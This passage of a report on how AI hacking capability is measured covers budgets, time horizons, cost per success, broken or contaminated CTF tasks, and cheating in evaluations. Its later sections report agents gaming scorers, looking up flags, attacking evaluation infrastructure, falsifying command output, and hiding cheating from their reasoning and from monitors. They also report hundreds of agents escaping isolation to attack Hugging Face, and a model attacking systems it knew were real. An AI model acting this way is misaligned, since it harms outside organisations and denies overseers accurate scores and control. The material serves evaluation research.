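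The apparent gain also depends on the starting budget. AISI reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on two software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. But published tests on one of them, Terminal-Bench, allow the equivalent of 0.9 to 7.3 million tokens, and going from 7.3 to 10 million added only 1.3 points. Anyone who claims that evaluators use too little compute therefore has to specify which evaluations.

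Many evaluators can still afford longer attempts. With the 50-million-token limit, AISI paid about $10 per attempt on average and never more than $60. Irregular's average costs ranged from less than $1 for easier challenges to nearly $100 for a few of the hardest. At $10 each, five attempts at 71 tasks would cost $3,550 per model.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

An evaluator can spend the same total budget on one long attempt or several shorter ones. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* compares the two by dividing a fixed token budget equally among independent attempts. On Terminal-Bench, a single attempt with 10 million tokens succeeded 65.7% of the time, while ten attempts with 1 million each produced at least one success 72.0% of the time.

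With less than about 5 million tokens in total, however, the single long attempt did better, because each of the ten short attempts ended too early. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget, and Claude Opus 4.6 did worse with ten attempts even at 10 million tokens. The comparison did not include hacking tasks. Splitting the budget would hurt on AISI's range The Last Ones, which no model had completed with fewer than 30 million tokens.

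The agent can also try several answers within one attempt. In AISI's CTF runs, the agent learned whether each submission was correct and could continue if it wasn't. On Terminal-Bench, repeated submissions raised the success rate by 12.4 points with this feedback and by 8.4 points without it, but the difference between these gains was not statistically significant. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, the gains were 25.2 points with feedback and 9.3 without. Feedback is realistic for many hacking tasks because attackers can see whether an exploit works, but evaluators need to make sure the agent can't guess the flag.

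### Time horizons at different budgets

The budget also affects a model's time horizon, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate. To estimate this, evaluators typically fit a logistic curve to the results. If t is the human completion time, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data, the probability of success is:

P(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

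For an 80% success rate, the horizon is e^((a − ln 4)/b). To estimate the horizon at a smaller budget, AISI counts a success as a failure if it came after that budget ran out. This affects long tasks most because they usually need more tokens.

Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased one recent model's 80% horizon from about 40 minutes to about 4 hours, and that of the best current models from about 2 hours to 14 hours.

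The 14-hour estimate needs particular caution. In an earlier AISI post, *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the longest task took 12 hours, and only six tasks took eight hours or more. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is an extrapolation. AISI had also said that it could not calculate horizons without the limit of 2.5 million tokens because models solved too many tasks. It kept the limit to compare models over time, although it knew that the limit understated their abilities. AISI had timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest.

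In February 2026, AISI estimated that the 80% horizon under the 2.5-million-token limit had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Leaving out any one model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend predicted.

AISI's later post reports that, for models released over the past year, the trend is about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which means the doubling time is shorter by a factor of about 1.6. The doubling time fell because the larger budget multiplied newer models' horizons by more than older models'. If it had multiplied every model's horizon by the same amount, the doubling time would not have changed.

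The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents* reports a doubling time of 67 to 91 days at the lower budget and 40 to 50 days at the higher one. It also gives AISI's estimate of 4.7 months, or about 143 days, for the lower budget. The shorter figures may cover only models from the past year, while the 4.7-month trend starts in late 2024. If so, comparing 143 days with 40 to 50 days would exaggerate the effect of the budget, because the periods would differ too.

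Other estimates use different tasks and success rates. According to AISI, the horizons that METR, a research non-profit, measured on software tasks imply a doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* describes a study in which Lyptus Research estimated that hacking horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. With 2 million tokens, the best models tested had a horizon of about three hours at a 50% success rate. Their horizon would be shorter at an 80% success rate, so this figure can't be compared directly with AISI's.

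### Cost per success

Irregular proposed measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number of successes. If ten attempts cost $10 each and two succeed, the cost per success is $100 / 2, or $50.

This figure depends on the limit for each attempt. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at a task, and each stops when it succeeds or reaches the limit. Without a limit, one would succeed after spending $6, one after $8 and one after $30, and the other seven would never succeed.

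| Limit per attempt | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | $50 | 0 | – |
| $6 | $60 | 1 | $60 |
| $8 | $78 | 2 | $39 |
| $15 | $134 | 2 | $67 |
| $30 | $254 | 3 | $85 |

Raising the limit on each attempt at first lowers the cost per success, because attempts that would have been cut off can finish. Later, most of the extra money goes to attempts that have already gone wrong, and the cost per success rises again. AISI and Irregular found this pattern on their difficult tasks. A higher limit lowers the cost per success only if each additional success costs less than the current average.

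AISI suggests using the lowest point of the curve to choose a budget. This makes sense for estimating what an attack would cost, but an evaluator who wants to know the most a model can do has to set a higher budget. In the example, an evaluator who stopped at $8 would report a 20% success rate and miss the attempt that succeeds at $30.

Kassianik and colleagues measured costs on Cybench in July 2026. They ran each challenge three times but divided the cost of all three rounds by the average number of challenges solved in one round. Their figures show that the cost covers all three rounds, because DeepSeek v4 Pro's $64.58 would otherwise come to about $1.70 per attempt, well above the limit of $0.75. The last column below therefore divides their published figures by three to match Irregular's definition.

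| Model | Limit per attempt | Success rate | Published cost per solve | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | $2.10 | 94.1% | $1.16 | $0.39 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $2.10 | 86.4% | $1.45 | $0.48 |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | $0.80 | 76.1% | $1.03 | $0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.10 | 76.2% | $3.18 | $1.06 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $2.10 | 9.4% | $0.42 | $0.14 |

GPT-5.6 Sol has the lowest cost per success because it refused 106 of 117 attempts and a refusal costs almost nothing. Cost per success is therefore misleading without the success rate. The two rows for DeepSeek v4 Flash come from the same attempts, with the lower cost limit applied afterwards. Raising the limit from $0.80 to $2.10 cost another $18.45 and produced about 12 more successes, at about $1.53 each.

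Spending more than $0.80 per attempt helped some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points (95% interval 10.3 to 29.1), but GPT-5.5 gained only 2.6 (0 to 6.0) because it had already solved most challenges for less.

Kassianik and colleagues also tested defensive work with BOTS v1, a set of questions about attacks recorded in security logs. Doubling DeepSeek v4 Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score by only 0.9 points (−4.9 to 6.9). They conclude that defensive work benefits less from extra spending, but GPT-5.5 gained 6.9 points on the defensive questions from spending more than $0.80, compared with 2.6 on Cybench, where it had little room to improve.

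### A gap in ability or in speed

When two scaffolds get different scores with the same model, one may be able to solve tasks that the other can't, or it may work faster. *Benchmarks as Software* examines this with Terminal-Bench. Under the standard time limits, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex scaffold than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic scaffold. When both had up to 32 times as long, most of the gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5.

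Most of the original gap was therefore due to speed. More than half of all failed attempts under the standard limits ran out of time, and the share ranged from 18% to 68% across scaffolds. Which score is more useful depends on the purpose of the test. With 32 times the usual limit, a 15-minute task can take eight hours. The delay may not matter to an attacker who can leave an agent running overnight, but it matters to someone who has to respond to an attack within minutes.

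The longer test also doesn't prove that the scaffolds are equally good. Two agents that eventually solve the same tasks may use very different amounts of compute, and a benchmark can't distinguish them well once both solve nearly all its tasks. An evaluator should therefore compare success rates at several time limits and report the tokens used.

Time limits can affect comparisons between models in the same way. Cole and colleagues tested six models on OWE-Bench, which measures engineering rather than hacking, with limits from 1/128 of the full time upwards. GPT-6 Astra did better than Claude Fable 5.2 at shorter limits, but Fable did better with the full 4 to 18 hours. A ranking from short attempts may therefore not hold for long ones.

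### When to stop repeating a test

Evaluators usually choose the number of attempts in advance, so they may keep repeating tests whose results are already clear. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces optstop, a free tool for checking during an evaluation whether more attempts are worthwhile. It estimates a credible interval, a range that contains the true success rate with a chosen probability, and ends testing when the interval is narrow enough or is no longer shrinking noticeably. It works on single tasks and groups of tasks.

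Pilditch tested optstop in *Knowing When to Stop* (2026), using 97% intervals and a target width of five percentage points. The tests covered nine combinations of scoring method and performance level, nearly all with 200 questions and ten attempts per question. Optstop would have saved between 57% and 97% of the attempts, and its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 points on average.

The savings would probably be smaller for hacking evaluations, which usually include fewer attempts. If attempts are treated as independent and the success rate is near 50%, a 97% interval five points wide requires about 1,900 attempts. With 71 tasks and five attempts each, the interval would be about 12 points wide, so Optstop would have to use its second rule or run every planned attempt. Saving even a few attempts is still worthwhile when each costs tens of dollars.

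Stopping early is riskiest when successes are rare, because a single success may be what the evaluator is looking for. If the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop multiplies the interval's width by five before comparing it with the target, so with a five-point target the actual interval must be narrower than one point. Pilditch's main experiment did not test this safeguard, because even the weakest model succeeded about 5% of the time, but he examined it separately. The main tests covered question answering and writing, not agents that hack.

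Optstop can reduce the number of attempts, but it doesn't determine how many tokens each attempt should be allowed. If an agent needs 20 million tokens to solve a task, repeating the test with a limit of 2.5 million only gives a more precise estimate of how often the agent fails at that limit.

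## Flawed tasks and remembered answers

Flag and crash tasks allow the automatic checks that Glazunov and Brand recommended, whereas a judge reading a written answer may accept an explanation that only sounds right. But these checks show only that the agent submitted the right string or that its input crashed the program. The agent may still have found an easier route than the designers intended, read the answer online or remembered it from training.

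*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* estimates how often this happens. Six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, attempted 240 challenges from Cybench, InterCode-CTF and two other collections, and recovered 1,056 flags. For 72.9% of the flags, the transcript showed an executed attack that led to the flag. For another 10.9%, the agent worked out the flag in its reasoning, and human reviewers confirmed the derivation. The remaining 16.2% had neither kind of support, a share that ranged from 8.6% on CTFTiny to 31.0% on Cybench.

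In 151 of the unsupported cases, the agent found the flag without attacking anything. Only 17 involved memory or an outside source. Some of the 151 are probably legitimate solutions, because the intended solution to a very easy task may be little more than printing a file. According to the paper, even a human reviewer can't always tell such a solution from a shortcut.

Deleting the bad tasks would not solve the problem, because only five challenges exposed their flag to all six models. In 40.3% of the 196 challenges that at least one model solved, some of the recovered flags came from an executed attack and others did not. Counting only flags with an executed attack lowered every model's score by 17.4% to 22.6% and changed the ranking. But this stricter count also excludes the confirmed derivations, and in a cryptography puzzle the derivation may be the skill the evaluator wants to measure.

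### How each fault changes a score

Broken tasks lower scores because even a perfect agent fails when a file is missing, a server no longer exists, or the stored flag is wrong. In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) found problems in 26 of the 210 NYU CTF Bench tasks they examined, although the benchmark's creators had checked by hand that the tasks still ran. Nine lacked the files needed to start their containers, and five lacked other essential material. The researchers list 11 tasks as beyond repair.

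Unintended solutions raise the scores of the models that find them. ddkang reports in *CVE-Bench v2.0* that two repairs to CVE-Bench, another test of hacking ability, closed shortcuts and lowered agents' success rates. Contamination also raises scores, but only for models trained on the tasks or their answers. It can therefore distort a comparison between an older and a newer model even if the tasks work perfectly.

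These faults can hide one another. Let b be the share of broken tasks, s the model's true success rate on the working ones, and q the chance that a shortcut or memory produces the answer when skill does not. The measured score is then:

S = (1 − b) × (s + (1 − s) × q)

Suppose that 10% of the tasks are broken and can't be solved, and that a model remembers the answers to 20% of the rest. If its true success rate is 50%, it scores 54%, because the two errors nearly cancel. But a model with a true rate of 10% scores 25%, which overstates its ability, and one with a true rate of 95% scores only 86%, which understates it.

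The formula assumes that nobody gets the flag in a broken task, but a model can if it remembers the flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* describes an InterCode-CTF task in which DeepSeek V4 Pro had to download a program and run it. The host no longer resolved, so the agent never downloaded or ran the program. It called the challenge well known and produced the correct flag anyway.

### An easy crash in CyberSecEval 2

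Glazunov and Brand found an unintended solution to some of Meta's advanced memory corruption tasks while reading Project Naptime's results. Several of the generated programs contained a function called `decode_char`, which converted a hexadecimal digit into a number. Any other character triggered an assertion, a line that deliberately stops the program when something is wrong. The programs often passed the model's input directly to this function, so the model could crash them with one non-hexadecimal character, without corrupting any memory.

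The scorer correctly recorded a crash. It could not have ignored failed assertions, because the intended solution to Glazunov and Brand's published sample task also ends in one. They therefore removed the assertion from `decode_char` and reran the tests.

| Naptime score with 20 attempts | With the assertion | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.76 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.60 | 0.58 |
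| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.56 | 0.39 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.53 | 0.47 |

GPT-4 Turbo lost more than a quarter of its score and its lead over Gemini 1.5 Pro. GPT-3.5 Turbo fell from slightly above Gemini 1.5 Flash to clearly below it. The flaw had therefore affected the models' ranking as well as their scores.

Extra attempts made the problem worse. Removing the assertion lowered GPT-4 Turbo's score by 0.21 when it had 20 attempts, but by only 0.04, from 0.36 to 0.32, when it had one. A shortcut that an agent rarely finds has little effect on a single-attempt score, but the agent will often find it at least once in 20 attempts. Evaluators who allow many attempts therefore need to inspect the successful ones especially carefully.

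### Asking for the flags directly

Turtayev and colleagues suspected contamination when their agent did far better on InterCode-CTF than earlier agents with similar designs. A version based on GPT-3.5 Turbo also sometimes submitted flags from unrelated tasks when it got stuck. In another run, the agent used the website address from a different task and found that task's flag instead.

Turtayev and colleagues then asked the agent to submit flags without solving the tasks, allowing it 12 turns per task. It got nine flags right, seven of them within two turns. The researchers interpret the quick answers as a sign that those seven tasks were straightforward. Two of the seven are the same task, listed twice in the benchmark.

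A quick answer could just as well come from memory as from deduction. To tell the two apart, an evaluator would need to know how many flags the agent could deduce from the task descriptions alone. They could measure this by making the same request for comparable new tasks that the model cannot have seen. Without this control, nine is not an estimate of how many flags the model had memorised.

It also doesn't set an upper limit on contamination. A model may remember how to solve a puzzle without remembering the exact flag, or remember the flag only when it sees a particular file. Even if the final agent remembered all nine flags, at least 72 of its 81 solves would be for other tasks, but it could have remembered methods for some of those. The flags from unrelated tasks are better evidence that the training data contained some of the material, since nothing in the current task would lead an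 agent to them. Turtayev and colleagues conclude that the training data probably included part of the material, but they can't confirm it.

### Indirect tests for contamination

Another approach is to compare tasks that differ in how much of the solution is public. *AICrypto* (2025) did this with 150 cryptography challenges, 85 of which had official solutions online. Models tended to do worse on those 85 than on the other 65, and the paper concludes that contamination did not meaningfully inflate the results. But organisers may be more likely to publish solutions to hard challenges, which could hide any benefit from having seen them. Players may also have published their own solutions to the other 65.

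Lee and colleagues instead changed the prompt, telling an agent called D-CIPHER not to use pre-trained knowledge or direct information about the task and to rely on its own reasoning. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash combined, this reduced the number of solved NYU CTF Bench tasks from 49 to 35 out of 360. They attribute much of the agent's original success to contamination.

The result doesn't fully support that conclusion. All of a model's security knowledge comes from pre-training, so a model that followed the instruction literally would also avoid using ordinary skills. A model may also be unable to tell whether an idea comes from memory. The paper also doesn't report how many tasks changed in each direction, so readers can't tell how likely a drop of 14 tasks is to occur by chance.

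### Answers found during a run

A model that has never seen a task can still look up the answer while working on it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, calls this solution contamination and distinguishes it from grader gaming, in which a model exploits a weakness in the scoring. In CAISI's Cybench runs, models used their coding tools to search the internet for flags and walkthroughs. In at least 0.3% of the logs, the model succeeded this way.

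The share can be much higher when the agent has a search tool. Lee and colleagues added one to D-CIPHER, and its success rate on NYU CTF Bench rose from 12.59% (68 of 540) to 24.07% (130 of 540). The logs contained 71 cases of what the researchers call cheating. The agent copied a flag from an outside source in 63 of them and used a published solution in the other eight. Copied answers could therefore account for the entire gain of 62 solves. In one case, the agent installed the benchmark's own Python package, which includes all the flags, and printed the one it needed.

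The prompt encouraged this behaviour by requiring the agent to begin with a web search and, for binary exploitation tasks, giving a search for "techniques and solutions" as an example. The experiment therefore shows how easily an agent can find these answers, but not how often it would look for them without such a prompt or whether it would cheat deliberately.

Blocking internet access prevents most of these cases, but it also removes a resource that real attackers use. Lee and colleagues describe one run in which the search-equipped agent read general guides to exploitation techniques, applied them to the program it was given and solved the task legitimately. An evaluator who allows this kind of research has to read the transcripts to distinguish it from copying.

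Simple filters don't help much. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* tested a detector that searched for suspicious keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported flags, but also 28.2% of the flags supported by an executed attack. The same command can be legitimate analysis in one task and a shortcut in another. CAISI instead has language models review whole transcripts against a list of known cheating risks for each benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. The reviewing model can also mark a success as an unintended solution.

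These reviews have to be repeated for every evaluation. Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato (2026) point out in *Benchmark Contamination* that a benchmark's designers can't certify that no model will find the answers during a run, because this depends on the model and the access it gets. Evaluators should therefore record both with each score.

### Private and generated tasks

Keeping tasks private, as AISI and Irregular do with some of theirs, helps stop models from relying on remembered answers. According to Angulo and colleagues, this prevents only direct leakage, in which the task itself enters the training data. A private task may still use a vulnerability described in a public report, and a model that has read the report may recognise the flaw. A new task may also follow a familiar pattern, which lets the model apply a standard solution without the reasoning that the designers wanted to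 test.

Keeping a benchmark private also makes its errors harder to find. Glazunov and Brand could find the `decode_char` flaw in Meta's tasks because they had access to the tasks. Outsiders can't check a private benchmark this way, so the evaluator has to pay for its own reviewers or give a few trusted outsiders access.

Generated tasks are easier to replace because a program can produce as many as the evaluator needs, each with different details. A model also can't have memorised the answer to a task that did not exist when its training ended. This is why Meta generated the CyberSecEval 2 examples, a choice that Glazunov and Brand praised. But a mistake in the generator can appear in many tasks, as the `decode_char` assertion did. The tasks also share a structure that later models may learn, even if every task is new.

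### Fresh competitions

Live CTF competitions offer a steady supply of new, human-written tasks with no published solutions yet. Entering several agents under separate accounts would clutter the scoreboard, but if they shared an account, a challenge would appear solved to all of them as soon as one succeeded. CTFusion therefore places a server between the agents and the competition. The server records each agent's progress separately, forwards only the first correct flag for each challenge and checks later submissions itself.

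Lee and colleagues tested three models in two agent systems on live tasks from five competitions in the summer of 2025. They allowed three attempts per task and about $3 per attempt. The average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the older tasks of NYU CTF Bench. All six combinations of model and agent did worse on the live tasks.

Contamination would produce this result, but so would harder tasks. Lee and colleagues compared the competitions using CTFtime's weights, a rough indication of difficulty. The live competitions had an average weight of 39.6 and the older ones 31.6. They consider the two sets broadly comparable but acknowledge that they can't separate difficulty from contamination. A better comparison would use tasks from the same competition series, released before and after a model's training cutoff.

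The live results are also imprecise. Judging from the published percentages, there were 176 live tasks, and each combination solved between nine and 17 of them. Most competitions last only a weekend, so the researchers could not repeat the tests often enough to calculate reliable confidence intervals. Their system also works only with competitions hosted on CTFd, and they could confirm that only 45 of 192 online competitions in the first eight months of 2025 used it.

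Organisers often publish the source code and solutions to their tasks after a competition, so a new model tested on the same tasks a year later may have seen the answers in training. Testing the new model in a new competition avoids this, but the two scores are then hard to compare because the tasks are different.

Live competitions also let evaluators rank an agent against human teams, but that ranking has become less informative. Include Security's *CTFs in the AI Era* (2026) reports that 16 teams solved every challenge at the 2026 BSidesSF competition in San Francisco, and that the top ten had fully automated the process. The year before, only the winning team had come close to solving everything. The company also notes that easier challenges are often small variations on published ones, so a new task may still be familiar.

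### Variants that keep the logic

In *Capture the Flags*, Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026) modify existing tasks instead of writing new ones. Their tool, Evolve-CTF, changes the text of a Python program but not what it does, so the same solution strategy still works. It can rename variables and functions, add comments, or insert loops, conditions and functions that have no effect. It can also apply PyObfuscator, an existing program that encrypts text strings and compresses the code. After each change, the tool runs a reference solution to confirm that the task still works.

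The researchers produced 24 versions of each of 16 tasks, including the original. They ran 13 model configurations five times on each version, so every row in this table summarises 1,040 attempts.

| Change to the program | Solved |
|---|---|
| None | 98.0% |
| Names replaced | 97.3% |
| Comments added | 97.0% |
| Loops added | 88.5% |
| Loops, conditions, functions and comments added | 64.0% |
| The same additions, with names replaced | 55.7% |
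| PyObfuscator alone | 28.4% |

The first few rows show that the models did not depend on familiar names or on the exact text of the program. The changes further down also made the code harder to read, so the lower scores there don't show that the original successes came from memory. With all four kinds of addition, the models made almost twice as many tool calls as on the originals. In 97.9% of all failures, the agent reached the 200,000-token limit, so some of these attempts might have succeeded with a higher limit.

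Three of the 16 tasks inflate even the 28.4% success rate on obfuscated programs. In these tasks the agent only has to run the supplied program, and nearly every model solved them however much the code had changed. If the models always solved them, they account for almost 19 of the 28.4 percentage points, and the success rate on the other 13 tasks is about 12%. Honarvar and colleagues recommend dropping such trivial tasks from evaluations.

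The method takes little work once the tool exists, but it needs tasks with source code and a working reference solution. Honarvar and colleagues had to leave out some InterCode-CTF tasks because of problems with the source code or solutions, including a bug that they reported to the benchmark's maintainers. They also chose tasks that strong models could already solve, since making an unsolved task harder would reveal nothing. The 98.0% is therefore a result of this selection and a poor measure of how models do on CTF tasks in general.

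Changing only the surface of a program leaves its flag the same, so a model that remembers the flag could still submit it for every version. The models rarely solved the obfuscated programs, which suggests that they seldom did this. An evaluator could test for it directly by changing the flag as well. The scorer would then reject the old flag, and submitting it would show that the model had remembered or looked up the answer.

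## Cheating and actions outside the test

An agent cheats when it gets the success signal in a way the evaluator has ruled out, so an unplanned solution is not always cheating. Suppose an agent has to take over a web server and does so through a flaw that the task's designers overlooked. This is cheating if the rules allow only one particular flaw, but if they allow any flaw, it is a legitimate solution and perhaps a better one than the designers had in mind.

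Published definitions of cheating differ on borderline cases. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) counts as cheating any shortcut an agent takes to the goal that is outside the task's scope or that the rules explicitly forbid. METR (2026) counts strategies that the task disallows and any use of bugs in the evaluation environment to improve the result.

Hacking tasks make the distinction difficult, because the agent's job is to break into things. For example, an agent might be told to find a flag somewhere on a small network, with no mention of the scorer, the machine that checks the flags. The agent finds that it can reach the scorer, breaks into it and reads the answer. This is cheating under METR's definition. Under AISI's, it depends on whether the scorer was in scope, which is unclear from the instructions. Human contestants would know to leave the organisers'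 machines alone, but a real attacker would take a password from any machine that had one.

The evaluator has to decide both whether the run counts as a solve and whether the agent disobeyed. In this example, the run isn't a solve because it doesn't demonstrate the skill the task was built to test, and the agent didn't disobey because it broke no stated rule. Breaking into the scorer may have been harder than the task, so a score of zero is poor evidence that the agent can't hack.

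### How often agents cheat

AISI examined attempts at its own hacking tasks, each of which has a defined scope and a set of rules. It did not prompt any model to cheat. A language model acting as a monitor read each agent's reasoning and actions and marked the runs in which the agent tried to cheat. All five models did so in some runs. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rates:

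| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% (67 of 475) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

If the other models also had about 475 runs each, the differences among the three OpenAI models could easily be due to chance, while the gap between GPT-5.4 and Mythos Preview probably isn't. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI concludes that cheating depends on a model's training and not just its ability.

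Agents commonly searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems other than the target (including the one they were running on) or probed the evaluation software for the answer. In one case, AISI had misconfigured a task by mistake, which made it impossible to solve. The agent kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, setting off a security alert. AISI says the attempt could have succeeded if the infrastructure had been less secure.

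AISI doesn't report scores with and without the cheating runs. Its percentages can't be subtracted from a success rate because they count attempts to cheat, many of which may have achieved nothing. Removing the successes among GPT-5.4's 67 runs marked as cheating would lower its score by at most 14.1 points, which assumes that all 67 captured the flag. The real effect is probably smaller. For its published capability results, AISI also checks transcripts by hand and says that, to its knowledge, no successful cheating remains in those results.

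### What transcript review can find

Evaluators can rarely read every transcript. An earlier case study by AISI covered 6,390 transcripts from nine models, many of them longer than 10,000 words. At 250 words a minute, one person would need 4,260 hours, or more than two working years, to read that many transcripts of 10,000 words each.

AISI's researchers therefore read a sample and ran quicker checks on the rest. They counted the messages in each transcript, since a very short successful run could mean that the model had guessed the flag or that the scoring was broken. They found no such runs. When they counted tool calls, they found that one model had called the submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts, mostly to submit refusals. They also had a language model label individual messages, but they gave it only the agents' commentary, so it would have missed cheating that was visible only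 in the commands. AISI's newer monitor reads the actions too.

A monitor misses some cheating and flags some honest runs. Suppose that agents cheat in 100 of 1,000 runs, and that the monitor catches 80% of these but also flags 5% of the honest runs. It flags 125 runs, including 45 honest ones, and misses 20 runs with cheating. The reported rate is then 12.5%, although the true rate is 10%. AISI describes its own rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed cases. They are lower bounds only if missed cases outnumber false alarms. AISI revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms.

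Asking the agent whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's tests, models did not consistently admit to their attempts and described them as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning revealed the attempts only sometimes. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning for 87% of its cheating actions, because it chooses when to reason in writing. The Decoder also reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the violation in 40% of cases.

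This may become a bigger problem with newer models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But OpenAI also found that Astra is less likely to write anything incriminating in its reasoning and can sometimes evade monitoring when instructed to. Part of the drop in flags could therefore come from poorer detection. Poorer detection is unlikely to explain the whole drop, because Astra also did better in OpenAI's other alignment tests.

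Reviewing very long transcripts thoroughly is expensive. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts from an OpenAI evaluation, many of them millions of tokens long. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 in free model credits. The credits come to roughly $300 per transcript, although they also paid for analyzing more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. By comparison, an attempt at one of AISI's hacking tasks cost about $10 on average.

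METR had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation. The reviewing agents overlooked a large amount of data in an early chart and invented differences between two datasets. They also tended to take the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a deceptive code submission without making clear that it was malicious. METR caught these errors but expects that there are more.

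Agents had also falsified the recorded output of some commands in about 7% of the transcripts. METR found only small and obvious tests of this kind but could not rule out subtler ones. Evaluators therefore need a second record that the agent can't alter, such as network logs kept on a separate system.

### Three scores from the same runs

Once reviewers have found the cheating runs, they still have to score them. Let h be the number of honest successes, f the number of honest failures and c the number of runs in which the agent got the success signal by cheating. There are three possible success rates:

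- cheating counts as failure: h / (h + f + c)
- cheating runs are left out: h / (h + f)
- cheating counts as success: (h + c) / (h + f + c)

A success rate can count cheating runs as failures, exclude them, or count them as successes. With 40 honest successes, 40 honest failures and 20 cheating runs, these methods give 40%, 50% and 60%. The first rate is never higher than the second, and the second is never higher than the third.

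METR faced this choice in June 2026 when it tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon on software tasks. It detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested in the same scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR published all three estimates of the horizon at a 50% success rate.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Time horizon | 95% interval |
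|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Success | over 270 hours | not given |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, and METR considers none of them a robust measurement. Leaving the runs out removed all data for several of the long tasks, which largely determine where the fitted curve falls to 50%.

Each way of scoring a cheating run assumes something about what the agent would have done without the shortcut. Scoring the run as a failure, which is METR's standard method, assumes that the agent would have failed. This can understate the ability of a model that cheats on tasks it could have solved. Leaving the run out assumes that the agent would have succeeded about as often as in the remaining runs, which overstates its ability if it cheats mainly on hard tasks. Counting the run as a success makes sense only if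 the shortcut uses the ability being tested and a real attacker could also take it.

The best remedy is to close the shortcut and repeat the affected runs, although this costs money and the agent may find another shortcut. If evaluators can't do this, they should publish h, f and c so that readers can calculate all three rates. They should also publish the instructions, because METR believes that the wording of a task and of the scaffold's prompts can affect how often a model cheats.

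### Evaluations that reached real systems

In the summer of 2026, three organisations disclosed that agents under test had attacked real systems or people. All three had switched off the classifiers that normally block such behaviour, but their tests differed in the agents' internet access and instructions.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | July | April onwards | 25 to 28 July |
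| Runs involved | About 700 | 6 | 10 |
| Internet access | Closed, but agents got out | Open by mistake | Open on purpose |
| Limits in the instructions | Only one specified flaw allowed | None on where to look for the flag | No warning against actions on the open internet |

OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark similar to CyberGym. In each ExploitGym task, an agent has to exploit a specified vulnerability in a program and retrieve a flag. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to METR, about 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

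Many of the agents had tasks that could not be solved. It is hard to establish in advance whether a flaw is exploitable, and ExploitGym's developers estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs can't be exploited through the specified flaw. Agents with such tasks began looking for ways to cheat and soon worked out how to produce the correct flags without exploiting anything. But they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a reviewer to check their transcripts for the intended method. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked.

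OpenAI had no such reviewer, so the agents could have received full marks just by submitting the flags. Their score would then not have measured their ability to exploit the specified flaw. The agents' belief in a stricter check led them to look for ways to deceive it rather than to act honestly.

METR found that agents often recognised that the attack was outside their task, and that ethical doubts rarely stopped them. A scan of all the transcripts found three to six in which the agent considered alerting a human, and none in which it tried to. The investigation covered only part of the episode. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but METR states that nothing important to its conclusions was removed, except where the report notes it.

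After OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own evaluation runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that models had broken into the systems of three organisations in six of those runs. The prompt told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, which implied that any company it came across was part of the exercise. The model did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its partner Irregular.

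The three models involved reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised in all four of its runs that the system was real and continued anyway, in two of them on the grounds that the company must be part of the exercise.
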